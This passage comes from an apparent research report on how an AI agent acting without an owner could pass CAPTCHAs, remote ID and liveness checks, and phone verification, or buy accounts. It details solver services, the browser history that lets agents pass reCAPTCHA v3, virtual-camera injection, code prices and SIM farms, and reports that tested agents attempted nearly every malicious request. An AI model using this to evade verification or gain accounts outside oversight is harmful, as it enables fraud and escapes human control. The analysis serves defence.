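Ousat and colleagues conclude that solver services largely defeat puzzles but do very poorly against reCAPTCHA v3. The results support this with some qualifications. One service succeeded only 58% of the time on hCaptcha's hard setting, and five of the seven did not attempt hCaptcha at all. Removing the puzzle is also not enough to stop the services, since six of them beat Turnstile every time, and it usually shows no puzzle either. To explain the poor results against reCAPTCHA v3, Ousat and colleagues favour the view that a token made on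 a solver's own machines lacks the history that reCAPTCHA v3 scores.

Solving a puzzle therefore costs at most half a cent, which adds little to the cost of an account whose phone code costs 14 cents. Solving services passed reCAPTCHA v3 only 23% of the time on average, but the best one passed 63% of the time and charged no more than $3 per thousand. Even if it also charges for failures, each pass costs less than half a cent. The barrier is more serious if the site responds to a low score by asking for something a CAPTCHA solver does not supply, such as a phone code.

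Some solving services returned tokens within ten seconds, which suggests that they use software. Others took between 40 seconds and two minutes, which would fit human workers or a real browser. If a worker solves the puzzle, the CAPTCHA has correctly detected a human, but that person will not use the account.

Criminals already use these services routinely. Ousat and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the security company Kasada on 22 groups that try stolen passwords in bulk. Kasada found that 65% of the groups' attacks used solver services and home internet connections rented from others, although 85% of the targets had bot detection. The company sells bot detection, so it has an interest in making older products look weak.

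### Checks that score the visitor

Ousat and colleagues searched the landing pages of 350,174 popular sites for code from the same four products. They found it on 35,786, or about 10%.

| Product | Sites | Share of detected deployments |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 24,073 | 67% |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | 8,908 | 25% |
| Turnstile | 1,642 | 5% |
| hCaptcha | 1,164 | 3% |

More sites use these checks than the survey counted, because many put them only on sign-up and login pages, which it did not cover. The survey also could not show whether sites act on the scores. But the shares suggest that an agent is more likely to be scored in the background than to be given an image puzzle.

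Ousat and colleagues next sent agents to the login pages, with 20 attempts at each. Of the six agents they tested unmodified, Perplexity's Comet declined every time because of its safety policy, and Manus never succeeded. The agents that did well on puzzles came with built-in CAPTCHA-solving software. None solved certain harder hCaptcha puzzles, such as routing pipes and placing pieces. This is consistent with COGNITION, a study in which Wang and colleagues tested seven multimodal models (models that take images as well as text) on still CAPTCHA images. The models recognised objects well, but their success rates stayed below 20% on six kinds of puzzle that need precise positions, ordering or counting, even with better instructions and worked examples. They often described the right target but gave coordinates outside the permitted area.

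Only one agent consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3, and it ran inside a person's ordinary browser. Ousat and colleagues explained why with a controlled experiment in which they kept each of four agents the same and changed the browser and account it presented. Without an established history of ordinary use, all four agents scored 0.1 and failed. With that history, they scored between 0.7 and 1.0 and got in on at least 18 of 20 attempts. The few failures came from agents that did not finish the login. A newly created account made no difference.

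The version of reCAPTCHA v2 that stays hidden unless a visitor seems suspicious let in only two of the four agents, even with the established history. Turnstile's decisions depended on the browser software and on how each agent's clicks and typing reached the page, not on the history. Good results against one product are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will do against another.

The language model driving the agent had no effect on the reCAPTCHA v3 score. Ousat and colleagues tried four models in two agent programs, 100 times each, always with the established history. Between 55% and 99% of the attempts completed the login, and all of those scored at least 0.9. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, completed it 98–99% of the time. More capable models will therefore not make this check much easier or harder to pass, because it does not test anything they are better at.

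An ownerless agent starting from nothing would fail this check because it has no history, and a new account does not provide one. The sender of the email that Schneier published reported similar trouble. An agent without history could wait for an account to age, or obtain someone else's account or logged-in session. An agent left running by a former owner may have inherited the history it needs.

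Ousat and colleagues go further and argue that an established history, once obtained, can be reused at no measurable cost. Their experiment supports this for hundreds of logins to their own pages, but it did not test an account that signed up for thousands of services in a week. Google can see reCAPTCHA traffic across many sites and might lower such an account's score, in which case the attacker would have to replace the history as well as the banned accounts. Ousat and colleagues also point out that scoring changes over time and from site to site.

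### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

*HLL* suggests that agents still struggle with CAPTCHAs, while *Broken Gates* suggests that they easily pass the most common defence. The two teams measured different things. In the HLL simulator, every agent arrived as an unknown visitor and had to work out the answer and make a believable sequence of movements to pass. The reCAPTCHA v3 page in *Broken Gates* had no puzzle to solve, and the result depended on the browser's existing history.

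An agent can therefore do badly on one test and well on the other. GPT-4o-mini would probably have failed most of HLL's puzzles, but the reCAPTCHA v3 page gave it none to solve. Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly every puzzle on a clean page, but would probably still have scored 0.1 on reCAPTCHA v3 with an empty browser.

reCAPTCHA v2 shows its puzzle only when a visitor looks suspicious, so a visitor with a good history may never see it. Ng Chong of the United Nations University told Live Science that a tool he built in 2026 sometimes avoided the puzzle by imitating human browsing. When the photo grid appeared, the tool solved it within a few tries.

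Researchers were testing action checks like those in HLL well before the 2026 results. Ousat and colleagues cite two earlier teams that trained programs to move a mouse like a person and measured success by reCAPTCHA v3's score. One reached 97.4% in a simplified setting, and the other reached up to 99.6% after months of training. General-purpose agents fail such checks partly because nobody has trained them to move that way. Movement is therefore useful for detecting ordinary agents, but a poor signal against an attacker willing to train a program to imitate people.

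### How vendors have responded

CAPTCHA companies say that their products adapt. hCaptcha wrote in February 2026 that agents operating browsers were becoming more competent but were not an intrinsically new problem, and that it had built many detections and countermeasures. The company sells those countermeasures, but the results on its hard setting give the claim some support. Its small market share may also protect it, since solver services have less reason to invest in a product that fewer sites use. hCaptcha also tested agents on 20 common kinds of abuse, including opening multiple accounts, and reported in *Attack Prevention* that they attempted nearly every malicious request. If so, Comet's refusals in *Broken Gates* were an exception, and websites cannot rely on agents to refuse.

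Vendors are also showing fewer puzzles. Wikipedia moved to hCaptcha in 2026, and 爱范儿 reports that only about one user in a thousand now gets a visual challenge. This is easier for most people, but someone wrongly flagged as a bot may not know why. Cloudflare acknowledges in its help pages that real people can get stuck in repeated checks.

In June 2026 Google introduced a reCAPTCHA test in which the visitor makes hand gestures in front of a camera. The software extracts the positions of 21 points on the hand, and Google says it deletes the video afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Forget traffic lights, Google’s reCAPTCHA may ask for hand gestures*. By the end of the month people were reporting ways to bypass the test. Tom's Hardware's *Google's camera-based reCAPTCHA asks for a hand scan to prove you're human* concluded that it seemed only to inconvenience ordinary users, because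 an attacker could automate the whole sequence.

Ousat and colleagues advise websites to treat a solved CAPTCHA as weak evidence, to accept each token only for the request that produced it, and to tie a visitor's good standing to a device so that an attacker cannot simply use it on another one. Another of Google's changes is closer to this advice. In April 2026 Google launched Cloud Fraud Defense, the successor to reCAPTCHA. When it detects suspicious traffic, it can show a QR code for the visitor to scan with a phone, and an Android phone must be running a recent version of Google's own background software, as Cyber Security News reported. Those affected include people who have removed that software for privacy. PrivacySavvy's *Google’s New reCAPTCHA QR System Locks Out Privacy-Focused Android Users* warns that they could lose access to millions of sites.

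An agent on a rented server has no phone to scan the code, so it would need either a person with a phone or a device it could control remotely. Ousat and colleagues left the effect of device checks on an attacker's costs to future work. A phone costs far more than a CAPTCHA solve, but one phone, like one SIM card, may be usable for many accounts.

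## Tests of remote document and face checks

An agent that gets past a website's bot checks may still have to prove a legal identity before it can receive money or take on paid work. In a remote know-your-customer (KYC) check, software assesses the applicant's ID and selfie. Government laboratories have found that this software's error rates differ greatly between products.

### The steps of a remote check

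A full check has five steps, though some services leave out one or more of them.

| Step | What the service does | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the document | Extracts the name, birth date, number and portrait, and looks for signs of forgery | The applicant's photograph, or the chip in a passport |
| Checking records | Looks up the same details in a government register or credit file | A source the applicant does not control |
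| Matching the face | Compares a selfie with the portrait on the document | Two images from the applicant, unless the portrait comes from a chip or a government record |
| Testing liveness | Decides whether a live person is in front of the camera | The applicant's selfie or video |
| Screening the device and network | Looks for camera software, an unlikely location or a device that other applicants have used | The applicant's own device and connection |

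The last column matters because an applicant who supplies an image can also alter it. A passport chip is harder to tamper with because the issuing government digitally signs its contents, and any change breaks the signature. The FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, says banks and cryptocurrency businesses should identify customers from reliable, independent sources, and repeats this rule in *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*. Looking up a record exposes an invented identity, but stolen details match the record, so the face check has to catch the thief.

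### Forged documents

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial systems at a facility in Maryland. Its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally covered documents, face matching and liveness in separate tracks. DHS published the results under code names, but several companies have since said which system was theirs.

The document systems did worst. Seven examined genuine IDs from Maryland and California and fraudulent ones obtained through a DHS investigations laboratory, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Five accepted too many fraudulent documents to meet DHS's minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine ones. Only one met the standard on both counts.

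The minimum standard was fairly lenient, since a system that accepted just under 5.7% of fraudulent documents met it. Another system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. A third rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones, so it was at least three times as likely to accept a forged licence as a real one.

Microblink sells document checks and says it did well in the tests. Its *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) claims that nearly half the systems performed no better than chance. The published figures clearly support this for one system. Biometric Update reports that fake ID cards were also hard to detect in a 2025 competition at an academic biometrics conference.

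These rates may not apply to a licence made with an image generator, which may have different flaws from a physical counterfeit. The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2024), an industry testing standard, lists deepfakes and face morphs (blends of two people's faces) separately from other attacks.

### Matching faces and detecting live people

Face matching was much more reliable. DHS tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met all the minimum standards, and five met all the stricter goals. Some of the others failed before comparing any faces because they could not crop the portrait out of the ID properly, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.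 Paravision, one of the five, advertises itself as the *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, presumably because it counts resistance to look-alikes as an extra requirement.

A good match shows only that two images resemble each other. Liveness detection, which specialists call presentation attack detection, is meant to detect when the camera is being shown a photograph, a screen or a mask. Passive systems analyze only the image, while active systems also prompt the user to do something, such as turn their head. The main measures are the share of attacks a system misses and the share of genuine users it rejects.

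DHS tested six active systems and 12 passive ones. Three of the active systems met the minimum standard for missed attacks, but only one of the passive systems did. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives these figures for three of the best:

| System | Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Identy.io (active) | 0% | about 6% |
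| Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | under 0.5% |

Identy.io's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), emphasizes that its system accepted no attacks, but the system also rejected more genuine users than DHS's 5% limit allows. Paravision's product chief said the results proved that passive liveness was no longer the weaker option. One system is weak support for that claim, since the other 11 passive systems missed too many attacks. The comparison is also uneven, because the passive systems were tested on previously recorded samples, while the active ones were tested on real users in front of a camera.

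An earlier test by NIST, the US standards agency, shows how much the type of attack matters. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, ran 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine images. They adjusted each algorithm's threshold in two ways, first to reject 1% of genuine images and then to miss 1% of attacks. The best results for attempts to impersonate someone else were:

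| Attack | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine images fail | Genuine images rejected when 1% of attacks pass |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, with its edges out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

Different algorithms produced the best results in different rows, so no single product would do this well across the table. NIST kept some attacks secret because few or no developers could detect them reliably. A bank that wanted to stop 99% of type 4 attacks would have to reject a fifth of its genuine customers, even with the best algorithm for that attack. Averaging the scores of four good algorithms beat the best single algorithm against every type of impersonation.

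An applicant who wants a second account under a new name has an easier task, since they only need to avoid looking like the first account holder. NIST tested this separately, and the best algorithm missed 62% of type 4 attempts when it rejected 1% of genuine images. The algorithms date from early 2023 and current ones may be better, but the DHS results suggest that many products still have trouble.

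### In front of the camera or behind it

In all the NIST attacks, somebody held up a picture or wore a mask in front of a real camera. An injection attack instead feeds a false image or video directly into the data stream, for example through a virtual camera, a program that a phone or computer treats as a camera. Ngan and colleagues did not test injection attacks, and they warn that a virtual camera on a personal device is hard to tell from a physical one.

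This is a serious gap for anyone worried about ownerless agents. An agent on a rented server can produce image files, but it cannot hold a printed photo up to a lens without a person's help. The near-perfect scores against printouts and silicone masks are therefore little evidence of how an agent would do. Incode, which sells identity checks, says it met DHS goals for resisting injection in the document track, but the trade press describes that track only as a test of genuine and fraudulent documents.

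Device screening is the step most directly aimed at injection. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, notes that some products flag webcam plug-ins that can show prepared video instead of live video. But this evidence comes from the applicant's device, so the service must also decide whether to trust that device.

### Accounts opened with altered images

FinCEN issued that advice in a November 2024 alert, after banks had filed a growing number of reports about suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had altered or generated pictures of driving licences and passports, sometimes combining them with stolen personal details. They opened accounts this way and used them to receive and launder money from other frauds.

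Banks often detected the images only when they looked at the application again. A reverse image search might find the customer's face in an online gallery of generated faces, or the birth date might not fit the photograph. In other cases, banks looked more closely because of activity in the account, such as money leaving immediately after it arrived. These checks can lead a bank to close an account, but by then an agent may have used it for days or weeks.

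FinCEN asked banks to label reports of suspected deepfake fraud so that it could analyse them, according to American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise*. Even a complete count of these reports would leave out deepfakes that banks didn't notice, and the count may rise partly because banks have started looking for them.

Later warnings describe similar methods. After a meeting in June 2025, FATF reported that criminals in one jurisdiction had merged victims' and suspects' details into hybrid identities, opened bank accounts with them and got past face recognition. In June 2026 an Indian government unit warned that fraudsters might use fake job interviews and video calls to record people's faces, according to Prokerala's *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre* (2026). Such recordings could help fraudsters pass an active check, because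 the victim may have made the movements the check requires. The Indian advisory gives no count of actual cases.

A Dutch court case involved a man who in 2025 opened dozens of accounts in other people's names at ABN AMRO, a large bank that asked for a photo ID and a selfie. He got past this check by altering images of his own face, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). Some of the IDs came from social media, and others from people who had sent copies when answering an advert for a flat. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) adds that the scheme went on for months and that the accounts were used for frauds in which callers pose as bank staff.

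A man who forged photos to open bank accounts was exposed when he submitted a woman's ID with a male face, according to iProov (2026), a company that sells face checks. The Amsterdam court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, for 47 accounts, as reported in Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026).

The IDs in this case belonged to real people, so better forgery detection might not have helped much. The man supplied both images that the software compared. Using the portrait from a passport chip would have prevented him from tampering with the document photo, although he could still have altered the selfie to resemble it.

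### A thousand attempts

The checks look stronger in combination. If a document check accepts 13.8% of forgeries and a liveness check misses 1.7% of attacks, and their errors are independent, only about 0.23% of attempts get past both. But an attacker with a copy of a genuine ID may pass the document check almost every time, which raises the combined rate towards 1.7%. The US Department of Homeland Security's science directorate (DHS S&T, 2022) also cautions that parts of a system can interact in unexpected ways.

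Suppose, then, that a complete check wrongly accepts 1% of fraudulent attempts, that attempts are independent, and that an attacker can make 1,000 of them. The attacker can expect ten accounts. The chance of getting at least one is

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

and it passes 50% at the 69th attempt. Limits on retries change this only if the service can tell which attempts belong together:

| Rule | Attempts the attacker can make | Chance of at least one account | Expected accounts |
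|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 | 99.996% | 10 |
| Three tries per identity, identities not linked | 1,000, using at least 334 identities | 99.996% | 10 |
| Service links the attempts and blocks them after 50 | 50 | 39.5% | 0.5 |
| Service links the attempts and blocks them after three | 3 | 3.0% | 0.03 |

With a limit on attempts per identity, an attacker with plenty of identities could succeed as many times as before, but would need 334 of them. An agent with a single stolen passport would see its chance of success fall to 3%. A service can link attempts made under different names by looking for a shared device, network address or face. FATF lists several customers using one device as a warning sign.

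Services allow retries because their checks also reject genuine customers. If a check rejects 6% of them, as Identy.io's did, allowing three tries would reduce the share shut out to about two in 10,000, provided that the failures are independent. They often aren't, since someone with a poor camera may fail every time.

An attacker's attempts are not independent either, and this usually helps the attacker, because someone who finds a method that works will keep using it. At a 1% success rate, the Dutch fraudster would have needed about 4,700 applications to open 47 accounts, and the bank would presumably have noticed the failures, so his method probably worked far more often. An average error rate can make a check look safer than it is against an attacker who learns. A service that finds one fraudulent account should look for others like it among its existing accounts.

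### Small samples and willing account holders

Some of the best published scores come from small samples. In the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report*, the government's face check wrongly flagged none of 148 volunteers as fake. With so few people, the true rate of false flags could still be around 2%. A score of zero missed attacks is uncertain for the same reason, and it covers only the attacks that the laboratory chose, while someone with a new image generator can try others.

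Better tests could reduce those uncertainties, but they would not help with a person who applies honestly and then hands the account to an agent. A laboratory would correctly record the check as successful because the handover happens afterwards.

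## Prices of phone verification and resold accounts

An agent without a phone can get through phone verification by buying a one-time code from a seller who has thousands of numbers. These sellers publish their prices and stock online, so researchers can track the cost from day to day.

### How the trade works

A seller buys SIM cards in bulk and runs them in a SIM farm, or obtains virtual numbers from companies that supply phone lines to businesses. The customer chooses a platform and a country and pays for one verification code. The seller lends a number, the platform texts the code to it, and the seller passes the code on. The customer gets one account and usually loses access to the number.

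The seller keeps the SIM card and can reuse its number for another customer who wants an account on a different platform. Anton Dek, who led research on this market with Jon Roozenbeek, says in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* that one card can be used for hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover the cost of the card by selling codes for popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from selling codes for other services. Maleki and colleagues left this reuse across services out of their cost model, and one platform's cap on accounts per number does not prevent it.

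### The Cambridge index

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks the daily price of phone verification codes for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in Science in 2025, describes the index and presents a year of prices to July 2025.

According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. They wanted sellers whose prices and stock a program could read freely and whose codes were of comparable quality. Four sellers feed the index, with others in reserve. Each average gives more weight to prices at which more codes are available.

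This method suits a study of bulk buyers, but it may understate what a lone agent would pay, because an agent that wants three codes is a retail customer. The researchers' notes describe the second most visited seller as more expensive, more retail-facing and hidden behind a login. The stock figures are less reliable than the prices because the researchers suspected several of the ten sellers of reselling other sellers' codes, so the same phone number could appear in two sellers' stock.

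Over the year, a code cost $4.93 on average in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The differences between platforms were also large:

| Platform | Average price of a code worldwide |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| Amazon | $0.12 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

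The agent with $4.75 whose email Schneier published could have bought 18 codes at the average American price. The index also covers services that may matter more to an agent than social media, including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, online banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. Many of these require more than a code, however. AWS also requires a payment method, which code sellers do not supply.

Prices were still low at the end of 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and $0.08 for X when the index's public dashboard opened in December. Later that month, a Malaysian number cost $1.42 for WhatsApp, $0.66 for Telegram, $0.18 for Facebook and $0.05 for Google, according to a Malaysiakini article reposted on the blog Malaysians Must Know the Truth (2025). The sellers listed more than 1.7 million Malaysian codes.

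A code does not always produce an account. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. If the buyer pays for failed attempts, each account verified with 20-cent codes costs about 95 cents from the first seller and 22 cents from the second. A failed attempt may also lead the platform to ban the buyer's network address.

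Dek attributes much of this gap to virtual numbers, which are cheap but often carry data showing that they belong to a business provider, and many platforms block them. A number from an ordinary mobile carrier is much harder to tell from a consumer's, whether it is on a physical SIM card or an eSIM built into the phone.

### Why some codes cost more

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID to buy them. Both countries have expensive cards and strict rules, so their prices alone cannot show which factor matters more.

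Roozenbeek suggests that stricter vetting may make accounts on messaging apps more expensive than those on other platforms, and describes X as lax. Demand could also explain the difference. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to a visible phone number, so someone trying to influence voters in a country needs a number from that country. The Cambridge team found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. It found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily be used in another. A high price may therefore reflect strict vetting, high demand, or both.

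A platform can be hard to enter even if its verification codes are cheap, because the price of a code reflects only the phone check. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, tested how hard entry is for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence by opening fake accounts on seven platforms. Facebook blocked the new accounts immediately, although its codes are cheap. On TikTok and YouTube, their software could register without meeting a CAPTCHA. X and Instagram usually showed one, but the software could often send it to a solving service.

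People can also get around ID rules for SIM cards by using a card registered by somebody else. In August 2026, police in Ahmedabad, India, accused a SIM card seller for several phone companies of misusing customers' biometric data to obtain extra cards in their names. Singh (2026), in *Ahmedabad Cyber Police bust ‘Boss Scam’ ring, exposing 4,500 SIM cards*, reports that over about five years the man sold around 21,000 codes for shopping and gaming services at about 100 rupees (roughly $1) each. He also sold about 900 WhatsApp codes at around 250 rupees each. A second Indian ring charged $13 for a WhatsApp code, according to Amar Ujala's *13 डॉलर में बेचते थे व्हाट्सएप ओटीपी* (2026).

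These prices are well above the worldwide averages, which fits the theory that registration makes numbers scarcer, though two police cases are weak evidence. Registration can also mislead an investigator. In the Ahmedabad case, the number was in the name of a real customer who knew nothing about it. Some people may knowingly register cards for others. Singapore police arrested 20 people in August 2026 and investigated 42 more over SIM cards registered for illicit purposes, according to AsiaOne's *20 people arrested, 42 under probe for fraudulently registering SIM cards* (2026).

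### More than ten years of cheap codes

In 2014, Thomas and colleagues put the price of a verification code for a Google account at 14 cents. Of the recent averages for the UK and the United States, one is above that price and the other below. The comparison is rough because the newer averages cover many platforms, but codes are still cheap after a decade of work against fake accounts.

Public SMS gateways are applications that give anyone a free, disposable number for receiving messages (Moreno, Matic and colleagues, 2023). People use them to protect their privacy as well as to commit fraud. Since buyers still pay for codes, free numbers presumably fail often, either because platforms recognise them or because earlier users have already registered with them.

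Thomas and colleagues observed a fall in account prices, which Google reversed by restricting internet phone numbers. This shows that a platform can affect this market without any arrests.

### Whether raids reduce the supply

In October 2025, police in several European countries targeted a service in Latvia that supplied phone numbers to criminals, in an operation Europol called SIMCARTEL. According to Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation*, police seized 1,200 SIM boxes, 40,000 active SIM cards and five servers, and investigators linked the network to more than 1,700 frauds in Austria and 1,500 in Latvia. Police also arrested seven people. ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims* reported that the numbers were registered to people from more than 80 countries.

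TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* puts the number of accounts at over 49 million, or about 1,200 per seized card. The service must have used each number on hundreds of platforms, gone through many more cards than police found, or both. The Ahmedabad suspect sold only about five codes per seized card, which may help explain why he charged more.

Prices give little sign that SIMCARTEL had a lasting effect. The Science paper's year of data ended before the raid, but codes were still cheap and plentiful two months after it. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues used the Cambridge index to compare the lowest code prices in 2024 and 2025. Prices rose for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, fell for X and the Russian network VKontakte, and stayed the same for TikTok. A general shortage of numbers should have raised all six. The raid may still have disrupted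 the market for a few weeks, because a yearly comparison would miss a price jump in October that faded by December.

There were similar raids before and after SIMCARTEL. US authorities dismantled a SIM farm in New York the month before, according to CPO Magazine. 15min's *Rygoje išaiškinta „botų“ ferma* reported in November 2026 that searches in Riga, a year after SIMCARTEL, had turned up 4,450 SIM cards. That is about a ninth of the SIMCARTEL haul, but it suggests that the Latvian trade had not disappeared.

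A Russian law had a more visible effect on supply. In September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for third parties, sellers suspended sales of verification codes for Russian numbers, which had been among the cheapest in the world. The Cambridge researchers add that sellers operating from Russia still offered numbers from other countries. The suspension affected customers who needed a Russian number, but an agent that didn't need one could still buy a number from another country.

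### The British ban

In the United Kingdom, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm without a legitimate reason. The act dates from 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, and the ban took effect six months later. Offenders face an unlimited fine in England and Wales and a fine of £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland, according to the UK government.

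The Crime and Policing Bill defined a SIM farm as a device that can use five or more SIM cards, and a SIM card as removable and physical, which excludes eSIMs and virtual numbers. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records one peer's objection that technology had moved on since a parliamentary report in 2022. The fraud minister, Lord Hanson, considered physical farms the most immediate and proven risk and said ministers could widen the definition later, according to Comms Council UK (2026).

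Criminals can also stay below the threshold. The Ahmedabad suspects used devices that held four SIM cards at once. *Mumbai Cyber Crime* (Apraj, 2026) reported that police who broke up the second Indian ring, in Mumbai, seized 669 SIM cards and 100 mobile handsets. Under a rule like the British one, prosecutors might struggle to show that any single device in either case was a SIM farm.

Days after the ban took effect, the mobile operator VodafoneThree announced that it had helped police find suspected SIM farms. Jackson (2026), in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*, reports eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details. The suspects had allegedly used the farms to send scam messages, so the results show little about the supply of verification codes, although the same equipment can also supply them. Baldock (2026), in *VodafoneThree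 helps police crack down on SIM farms*, quotes a National Crime Agency official as saying that SIM farms let criminals create huge numbers of fake accounts.

Other British measures also target scam messages. New rules from the telecoms regulator Ofcom require networks to limit message volumes on pay-as-you-go SIM cards, according to Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators*. A card used only to receive verification codes would probably stay within the limit because it sends almost no messages.

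Penalties for companies that supply numbers could matter more than the ban on devices, because they can reach virtual numbers, which the ban does not cover. In October 2026 Ofcom fined the provider Tismi £437,500 for failing to prevent scammers from misusing its numbers (Jackson 2026, *Ofcom fines Tismi £437,500 for failure to prevent misuse*). The government has also planned a call for evidence on reducing anonymity in communications networks, according to the internet providers' association ISPA. If this led to ID checks for SIM cards, British rules would become more like those of Japan and Australia.

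The government may find it hard to tell whether the ban has worked. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which reviews official impact assessments, rated the plans for monitoring the ban and three other measures in the bill "very weak" and asked for specific indicators of success. The Cambridge team has suggested using its index. A British code cost 10 cents on average before the ban, so a serious shortage of cards should be easy to see in the price.

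### Buying a finished account

An agent can also buy an account that someone else has opened. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues averaged prices from three markets in 2025 and found that an Instagram account cost 0.8 euro cents and an X account 1.3 cents. A verification code for either platform costs several times as much on average. The cheapest Google accounts in 2014 were also cheaper than a code. Sellers save on phone numbers and may also be reselling stolen accounts.

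Accounts with more privileges are more expensive. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought accounts that were ready to run advertisements on Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube. These cost significantly more than ordinary accounts, with the largest difference on YouTube. They could not find ready-made advertising accounts for X, so they bought an ordinary account and set it up themselves. They left VKontakte out of this test because its advertisers must pass a government-run identity check. This suggests that the check deterred a small research team, but it doesn't show what the check would cost a determined buyer.

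Older accounts should also sell for more, since some services require accounts to be a minimum age. The price of an advertising account is a poor guide to how much more, because the buyer may be paying for the set-up work instead of the age. A buyer who receives only a password does not get the browser history that helps raise a reCAPTCHA v3 score.

Some suppliers hire people to open accounts. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (Héder, 2018) covers a year of job postings on a crowdsourcing site. The 7,426 campaigns contained about 1.86 million small tasks, nearly 90% of them connected to online promotion, and some asked workers to create accounts in bulk. These workers are real people and may use ordinary phones and browsers, so sign-up checks have little to detect.

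An agent might not need a bank account to buy in these markets. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that sellers of fake followers and comments relied mainly on cryptocurrency. Latvia's financial intelligence unit examined ten of the researchers' payments and could reliably trace only four to the seller's own wallet. The other six went through payment services that pool many customers' money, so investigators could not follow them using the public transaction record alone.

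### How long the accounts last

Buyers can't tell from an account's price how long it will survive. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake likes, comments, shares and followers, then identified the 30,011 accounts that delivered them. Five weeks later, the seven platforms had removed between 4% and 96% of these accounts from their sites. The average of the seven rates was 50.4%, compared with 13% in 2024.

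If platforms remove accounts at a constant rate, these figures imply an average lifetime for each platform. Combining the lifetimes with the account prices gives a rough daily cost of keeping 100 accounts open:

| Platform | Price per account | Removed within five weeks | Implied average life | Daily cost of 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 cents | 96% | 11 days | €6.58 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 cents | 55% | 44 days | €0.26 |
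| YouTube | 6.7 cents | 55% | 44 days | €0.15 |
| Facebook | 8.6 cents | 39% | 71 days | €0.12 |
| X | 1.3 cents | 82% | 20 days | €0.06 |
| TikTok | 7.2 cents | 4% | over two years | under €0.01 |
| Instagram | 0.8 cents | 22% | 141 days | under €0.01 |

X removed more than four-fifths of the accounts, but new ones are so cheap that maintaining 100 accounts there would cost only six cents a day. VKontakte removed accounts about twice as fast, and its accounts cost 55 times as much, so maintaining the same number there would cost about 100 times as much. That is €6.58 a day, which a profitable fraud could easily cover.

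The estimates are crude. TikTok's rate over five weeks cannot reliably predict its rate over two years, and the team priced different accounts from the ones that delivered the likes, which were doing conspicuous work. An agent using one account might keep it longer if it acted quietly, or lose it sooner if it sent hundreds of messages a day.

An account can also become useless without being deleted. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues began opening more accounts, YouTube asked for additional phone verification. If a platform sends the second code to the original number, an agent that rented the number for a single code probably can't receive it.

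## Stolen logins and hijacked sessions

An agent that takes over an established account does not have to rent a phone number or forge a passport, because the owner has already supplied a phone number, identity documents and a payment card. The service has no reason to ask for them again unless something looks wrong.

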